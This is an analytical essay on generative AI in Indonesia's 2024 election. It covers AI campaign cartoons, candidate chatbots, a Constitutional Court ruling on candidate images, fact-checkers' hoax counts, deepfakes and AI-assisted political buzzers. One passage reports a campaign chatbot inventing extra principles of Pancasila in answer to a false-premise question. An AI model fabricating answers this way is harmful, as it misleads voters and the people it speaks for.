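Some people were fed up with AI images, as Fahmi said, but mostly for a different reason. He thought AI failed because it could not represent a person. The critics were concerned about quality and artists' rights, and would presumably have objected to AI images of any subject. The chatbot came much closer to impersonating a candidate but drew less criticism. Prawira and colleagues suggest this may be because public attention was on images.

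Ganjar came closer to Fahmi's view. In January 2024 he wrote on X that AI pictures were good, but that handmade ones were more artful and felt more alive. According to Prawira and colleagues, he stopped using AI images in later campaign material. His team also bought an illustrator's picture of him and Mahfud with a penguin, which went viral and appeared on a billboard in Yogyakarta. Illustrators were angry at the time, so politics may explain this as much as his taste does.

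The study is limited because Prawira and colleagues favoured posts with more than 500 interactions, which probably over-represents strong opinions, and gathered their data after the campaign, when people may have misremembered their reactions. They also cite figures showing that the selfie tool produced 2.5 million interactions and reached 55 million viewers within 40 days of its launch, which counts against the idea that the public was weary.

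The paper says at one point that the cartoon reduced negative perceptions of Prabowo's human rights record, but elsewhere it says that such a claim needs support from interviews or social media data. The second position is better. The paper cites a December 2023 survey by Saiful Mujani Research and Consulting in which only 38% of the public knew about the human rights cases, and the cartoon could not have softened a negative view of that record among voters who had never heard of the cases.

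### The seventh principle of Pancasila

Fahmi also tested one of the two chatbots by asking for the seventh principle of Pancasila, Indonesia's state philosophy, which has only five. The bot gave him a sixth and a seventh. Rayda does not say which candidate's bot it was.

Chatbots like these generate a plausible continuation of a conversation. The bot answered a question about the seventh principle as if there were one, when it should have corrected the mistake. Any Indonesian politician would have done so, so the bot failed to represent its candidate on a point where his response was predictable. However, one wrong answer from an early-2024 chatbot is not enough to establish Fahmi's claim that AI *cannot* represent a person.

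The answer was false, but it was not disinformation, because nobody was trying to deceive. Neither campaign stood to gain from persuading voters that Pancasila has seven principles. Fahmi seems to have seen it similarly, since he said that such mistakes could ruin a candidate's credibility, which makes the candidate the main victim.

Chatbot errors are more dangerous when voters cannot spot them. Indonesians learn the five principles at school, but few could tell whether a chatbot had invented a detail of a candidate's farming policy. The campaigns built the bots to answer questions about their programmes, so a user who received a made-up promise in Ganjar's voice could reasonably have believed it was his. If a campaign discovered the error and left the bot running because voters liked the promise, that would be close to disinformation. Fahmi did not accuse either team of doing this.

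Fahmi's single test, using a question he picked to cause trouble, shows that a bot can fail but not how often it does. He would probably answer that objection with what he told Rayda about the bots: "you can't tell what people will actually ask". This is a fair point about any tool open to the whole electorate.

### The Constitutional Court on candidates' pictures

The Constitutional Court (Mahkamah Konstitusi) ruled on Gugum Ridho Putra's petition on 2 January 2025, in *Putusan Nomor 166/PUU-XXI/2023*. Gugum said that excessively polished images could make it hard for him, as a voter, to recognise the real candidate. He borrowed the French philosopher Jean Baudrillard's idea of "hyperreality", an artificial reality that looks more real than the thing itself. He asked the court to require images without digital or AI manipulation, or at least a legible label on manipulated ones.

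The case turned on two words in the 2017 election law, which defines campaigning as persuading voters by offering a vision, a mission, a programme "and/or" the candidate's *citra diri*, or self-image. The judges reasoned as follows:

1. Self-image differs from a programme because it includes how a candidate looks, and campaigns convey this through photographs and pictures.
2. A picture should not give an impression of the candidate's ability or appearance that differs from the truth.
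3. The constitution requires honest elections, and showing candidates as they really are is part of that honesty.
4. The law set no clear limit on "self-image", which left room for candidates to present a manufactured version of themselves.

This is how they arrived at the requirement for original, recent photographs. The second step resembles Fahmi's complaint that the cartoon did not reflect the real Prabowo.

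How the ruling would apply to another gemoy cartoon is less clear. The judges wrote about pictures as well as photographs, so a strict reading could include cartoons. But if a cartoon misleads voters at all, it is about a candidate's temperament rather than his face, and a requirement for recent photographs does little about that. The ruling fits retouched portraits better. Antara's *Pakar nilai penting putusan MK yang atur pelarangan kampanye dengan AI* mentions candidates in 2019 and 2024 who faced complaints that they looked too pretty on the ballot paper. Hadi and Gandryani (2025), writing in the Indonesian parliament's law journal, found that Indonesia still had no regulation specifically for AI in elections.

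Fahmi expected people to see the real candidate eventually and lose interest in the artificial one, but an expert whom Antara quotes in support of the ruling said that voters without a strong commitment to politics mostly decide by a candidate's face and appearance. These voters are also the least likely to watch all of a two-hour debate.

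## How far AI changed the spread of disinformation

Voters could see the cartoons and knew when they were talking to a chatbot, but Fahmi was also worried about AI content that people would not recognise. He had described such content at the ISEAS webinar on 21 July 2023, almost seven months before the vote.

### The forecast of July 2023

Fahmi expected AI to affect the campaign in four ways, according to a summary by ISEAS (2023):

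1. AI systems learn from input data, which is often biased. People could use the biased results to push a particular view of a candidate.
2. Candidates could use AI to produce campaign messages, post more often and reach more people. He considered this a positive use.
3. Chatbots could generate fake dialogue, which would influence opinion and give a false impression of engagement. They might also misunderstand the posts they were replying to.
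4. People who knew little about AI could use the same tools to promote a political agenda, producing an overwhelming amount of low-quality content.

He concluded that AI needed a regulatory body, both globally and nationally, to cover all its uses, including campaigning.

The first prediction is hard to check without knowing what data a system learned from. The second came true almost literally, since Prabowo's team ran a website that generated material for volunteers to post. The third and fourth concern disinformation, and Fahmi returned to them in February 2024. He told Rayda that buzzers used to write their posts and comments by hand, but could now type one prompt and get "hundreds of responses in a matter of seconds".

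### Four steps from writing to influence

As a description of the software, this is accurate. It also goes further than his 2021 account of buzzers, in which automation mostly helped to spread messages. But a comment has to get through four steps before it influences a voter:

1. Someone writes it.
2. An account posts it.
3. A voter reads it.
4. The voter believes it.

Writing disinformation with AI takes almost no effort, but there are still limits on how much can be posted, how many people it reaches and how many believe it. Suppose a team of buzzers runs 20 accounts, and the platform suspends any account that posts more than 30 comments a day. The team can write 300 comments a day by hand or 30,000 with AI, but it can post only 600 without risking suspension. The first 300 reach 3,000 people, and the next 300 add only 1,000 more because they mostly reach the same people. If 2% of readers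 believe what they read in both cases, AI raises the number of people persuaded from 60 to 80.

| Daily result (invented numbers) | By hand | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Comments written | 300 | 30,000 |
| Comments posted | 300 | 600 |
| People reached | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| People who believe a comment | 60 | 80 |

The team writes 100 times as much but convinces only a third more people.

Fahmi's claim could be stronger with different numbers. If the same team had 500 accounts, it could post 15,000 comments a day instead of 300 and might reach far more people. His claim therefore matters most where a shortage of writers limited how much buzzers could post.

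AI may also help with the later steps. It can word every comment differently, which makes a group of accounts harder to detect and helps them stay online. Fake engagement can work without convincing anyone of a particular claim, because a post with hundreds of approving replies looks popular even to someone who reads none of them. These are good reasons to take the claim seriously, but they show only that AI could have made a difference.

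### What the fact-checkers counted

The longest series of figures comes from Mafindo, the Indonesian Anti-Defamation Society, which checks rumours and publishes corrections. The totals below are from Fajriansyah's *The Spread of Hoax News Increases During the 2024 Election* (2024). The counts of political hoaxes are from *Melindungi Pemilih dari Disinformasi, Kolaborasi Multipihak Belum Efektif* (2024), a newsletter from Koalisi Masyarakat Sipil Lawan Disinformasi Pemilu, a coalition of civil society groups. The last column is the total minus the political hoaxes.

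| Year | All hoaxes | Political | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 997 | 488 | 509 |
| 2019 | 1,221 | 644 | 577 |
| 2020 | 2,298 | 700 | 1,598 |
| 2021 | 1,888 | 428 | 1,460 |
| 2022 | 1,698 | 549 | 1,149 |
| 2023 | 2,330 | 1,292 | 1,038 |

Political hoaxes more than doubled in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. The approaching election explains this rise better than AI does, though the rise resembles the flood Fahmi predicted. Other hoaxes fell by about 10%. AI can write a false health tip as easily as a false story about a candidate, so if it had caused the rise by making hoaxes easier to write, both kinds should probably have increased.

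The figures also depend on how many stories fact-checkers can handle. Fajriansyah puts their capacity at 400–500 a month, so time spent on political hoaxes may have left less for other hoaxes. Harry Sufehmi, Mafindo's founder, told AFP in a report carried by the Malaysian news site Sinar Daily that his side could not monitor hundreds of thousands of new posts a day and that "only machines can". The number of AI comments could therefore have been much larger than any figure in the table.

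The communications ministry, Kominfo, counted hoaxes and copies separately. By 31 January 2024 it had found 238 election hoaxes in 3,087 pieces of content, or about 13 pieces for each hoax. So much of the volume came from repetition, which was already easy before generative AI. Rewording each copy would be a new use for AI, but Kominfo's figures do not show how many copies were reworded.

None of these counts gives the share of hoaxes made with AI. Rumah Pemilu's *Disinformation Turbulence Ahead of the 2024 Elections* (2024) breaks the hoaxes down by theme. False claims that somebody supported a candidate made up 33.1%, corruption accusations 12.8%, election fraud 5%, and ethnic and religious issues 3.9%. A deepfake could fall under any of these themes. In *Visual Criminology Analysis of Political Hoax Content in Indonesia*, Pardede and Ramailis (2025) studied six hoax topics from the fact-checking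 site TurnBackHoax. They chose these topics because they involved AI, so the sample can't be used to calculate AI's share of all hoaxes.

### More hoaxes, less division

Rumah Pemilu also lists how many hoaxes flattered or attacked each of the six candidates for president and vice-president. The figures add up to 370 flattering mentions and 339 hostile ones. Anies received 206 of the flattering mentions, more than seven times Prabowo's 28, and lost heavily. Favourable hoaxes were clearly not enough for him to win, though he might have done even worse without them.

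Mafindo's chairman, Septiaji Eko Nugroho, made a similar distinction in May 2024. According to Fajriansyah, he said there were more hoaxes than in 2019, but that the 2019 hoaxes had divided society more. This is his judgement rather than a measurement, and politics may explain much of the difference. Jokowi and Prabowo had led the two hostile camps in 2019 but were on the same side in 2024, so there was less division for hoaxes to deepen.

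Hoaxes also shifted from text and photos to video, according to Fajriansyah. TikTok's share of hoaxes rose from 9.3% in 2023 to 21% in early 2024, and a single account could produce four or five videos a day. AI voices are a better example of this shift than the AI-written comments Fahmi cites. Fact-checkers found these voices among the hardest material to check, and their tools for detecting AI audio gave only about 70% confidence.

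According to Fulcrum, the 2024 election was perhaps less about blatant slander and identity politics, and more about subtle psychological manipulation that generative AI made possible. The low share of ethnic and religious hoaxes fits the decline in slander and identity politics. The shift to AI-enabled manipulation is harder to establish, because the new alliance between Jokowi and Prabowo could have softened the campaign without AI.

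### Propaganda on X

Studying individual posts can show what AI was used for. Pambudi, Prajarto and Irawanto (2025), in *Analisis Pesan Propaganda selama Pilpres 2024 di X*, followed trending topics on X from September 2023 to February 2024. They saved posts that looked like propaganda and sorted them into disinformation, malinformation (true material taken out of context) and misinformation (false material that people may spread by accident).

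Disinformation was the largest group, and they found only two examples of misinformation. They call the use of AI new in Indonesian presidential propaganda, but only a handful of their many examples involved it. Three were the deepfakes of Jokowi, Soeharto and Surya Paloh. A fourth, like Golkar's Soeharto deepfake, made a dead man speak. Posted on 27 December 2023, it animated a photograph of Elang Mulya Lesmana, a student killed in May 1998, and gave him a voice to tell his story. It attacked Prabowo over the killing and disappearance of activists under Soeharto.

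The fifth was the Prabowo campaign's chatbot. Pambudi and colleagues say it was the one that gave Fahmi a made-up seventh principle of Pancasila, and that the campaign removed the chatbot after people on X discussed its answers.

Most of the other examples needed only ordinary editing or none at all. Someone cut seven words from a speech in which Prabowo said he wanted power only for the good of the people and the nation, so that he seemed to say simply that he wanted power. The edit worked because most of the speech was real. Others swapped the sound on videos of two rallies, so that the crowd greeting Anies chanted Prabowo's name and the crowd greeting Prabowo chanted Anies's. Supporters of Ganjar shared a poll dated 12 December that showed him in the lead, although the pollster had interviewed people between July and September. Cheaper AI would have added little to any of these.

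The study shows the variety of propaganda well but is a poor guide to how much there was, because Pambudi and colleagues gathered the posts through one author's own account and did not count them by type. They also define disinformation rather broadly. They include a news video that contrasted two real answers Jokowi gave about Gibran's candidacy, which is fair criticism, and the Soeharto video, although Erwin Aksa stated in his caption that it was made with AI. The caption weakens the case that he meant to deceive, but people who saw a copy without it could still have been misled.

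The study also covered prominent topics rather than replies, so it could easily have missed hundreds of AI comments under a politician's post. It is therefore stronger evidence about well-known fakes than about Fahmi's claim.

### "Still reasonable"

Wasisto Raharjo Djati, a political researcher at Indonesia's National Research and Innovation Agency, took a calmer view than Fahmi. Shortly after the Soeharto video appeared, he told BenarNews that the use of AI in the election was "still reasonable", though Indonesia would need special rules in future. An analyst cited in the article, apparently Wasisto, said the campaigns had been free of AI misinformation until that video.

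This was too generous. The Elang video had already appeared during the official campaign, and the Arabic speeches shortly before it. The fake scolding of Anies followed about two weeks later. But "reasonable" is a fairly accurate description of the scale, since Pambudi and colleagues found few AI fakes among a large amount of ordinary propaganda.

Assessments of elections in other countries reached similar conclusions. The Munich Security Conference's *AI-pocalypse* concludes that, up to September 2024, AI-enabled disinformation was less common and less effective than widely expected. The Knight First Amendment Institute found that AI had not fundamentally changed political misinformation, but it looked only at known cases, which would probably not include a successful network of AI commenters.

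### Talk of fraud after the vote

The days after the vote were a good opportunity for disinformation. In 2019, according to ISEAS's summary of the July 2023 webinar, false stories had fed distrust of the electoral system, and riots followed the announcement of the results. Fahmi divided the complaints of fraud that he analysed from 14 to 23 February 2024 into two groups, as Movanita reports:

- Before the vote, people complained of political intervention, ethical violations and abuse of authority at the Constitutional Court.
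- From voting day onwards, they alleged fraud in Sirekap, the system that the General Elections Commission used to compile results.

None of the findings Movanita reports involve AI content. Both complaints were about institutions, and people had real events to argue about, including the court ruling that let Gibran stand. Fahmi called for a forensic audit of Sirekap so that the organisers could show whether the suspicions were justified. This was a sensible response, because the dispute was about a counting system and removing fake videos would not have settled it.

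His analysis still cannot rule out AI-written posts, because a complaint about Sirekap looks much the same in Drone Emprit's data whether a voter or a chatbot wrote it. Tempo's *CekFakta.com Coalition Records 56 Hoaxes During Election Day* (2024) describes 131 news outlets monitoring social media and messaging apps from 5 a.m. to 8 p.m. The coalition recorded 56 hoaxes, but people could easily have produced that many in a day without AI.

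### The woman in the pink headscarf

The clearest later case linking buzzers with AI came from the protests of August and September 2025. Footage went viral of a woman named Ana demonstrating near the House of Representatives. People called her "Ibu Jilbab Pink" (the woman in the pink headscarf), and pink became a symbol of the movement. A video then appeared in which she seemed to use crude language against President Prabowo. Fact-checkers at the news agency AFP found that it was a deepfake.

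Mujahidah and Wulandari (2026), in *Deepfake Disinformation by Political Buzzers*, examined 15 hostile Instagram items from 3 September to 22 October 2025 and interviewed five experts. They sorted the items as follows:

- Eight attacked the movement's symbol, for example by equating pink with anarchism or calling for Ana's arrest.
- Four attacked her identity, mostly by repeating a claim that she had special needs. It came from someone who said she was Ana's niece and a police officer.
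- Three invited people to argue about whether she was a suitable symbol.

The deepfake made Ana appear to say something she had not said, but the rest of the campaign relied on labels, hashtags and a rumour, all of which buzzers could have produced in 2019. Repeating the rumour did not require AI either. It reappeared on a second account the same day and again four days later, which may have made one unverified claim look like several independent reports.

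It is also uncertain whether buzzers were responsible. Mujahidah and Wulandari called accounts buzzers if they behaved like buzzers, repeating the same labels within a short time and posting persistently. They acknowledge that they did not establish who owned or paid for the accounts. Some of the evidence of coordination is weak. For example, two accounts used #CancelBravePink two days apart, which ordinary opponents of the protests might also do. Because they selected only hostile posts, the 15 items cannot show how common such material was.

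This method would also struggle to catch the buzzers Fahmi described. These accounts were identifiable because they used identical labels, but a buzzer with a chatbot could have had each account make the same accusation in different words. If AI-written comments became common, studies that look for repetition might even find fewer buzzers.

The case shows how a fake can work without convincing everyone. One of the experts, a digital rights activist, said that doubt alone might be enough to weaken the protesters' resolve, so even an argument over whether the video was real could help its makers. Corrections were unlikely to end that argument, as another expert cited a 2023 study by the think tank CSIS in which 81.4% of respondents had never read a fact-checker's correction. A third thought that arresting activists silenced people more directly than attacking them online. That seems right,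 and it is a reason to be careful about how much to blame on a deepfake.

### Regulating AI or regulating accounts

Two years after Fahmi called for national and global regulators, the debate had changed little. Indra (2025), in *Democracy under threat as generative AI distorts information*, reported from Yogyakarta that experts were still urging officials to act immediately on AI's threat to democracy. In April 2024, Fahmi said that rules should not infringe freedom of speech, but he was discussing campaigning rather than AI, so this condition qualifies his earlier call without withdrawing it.

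A body that regulates AI tools would mostly affect the first of the four steps, writing. It could require companies to label AI video or refuse to clone politicians' voices, which might have stopped some of the deepfakes. It would do less about comments, because buzzers could switch to a model that runs on their own computers, and a short comment is hard to trace to any software. Limits on how many accounts one person can run would restrict posting, whether a human or a machine wrote the text. They would also fit Fahmi's condition better, since nobody would have to judge what a comment said. But proving who runs an account may mean collecting people's identities, which would put anonymous critics of the government at risk.
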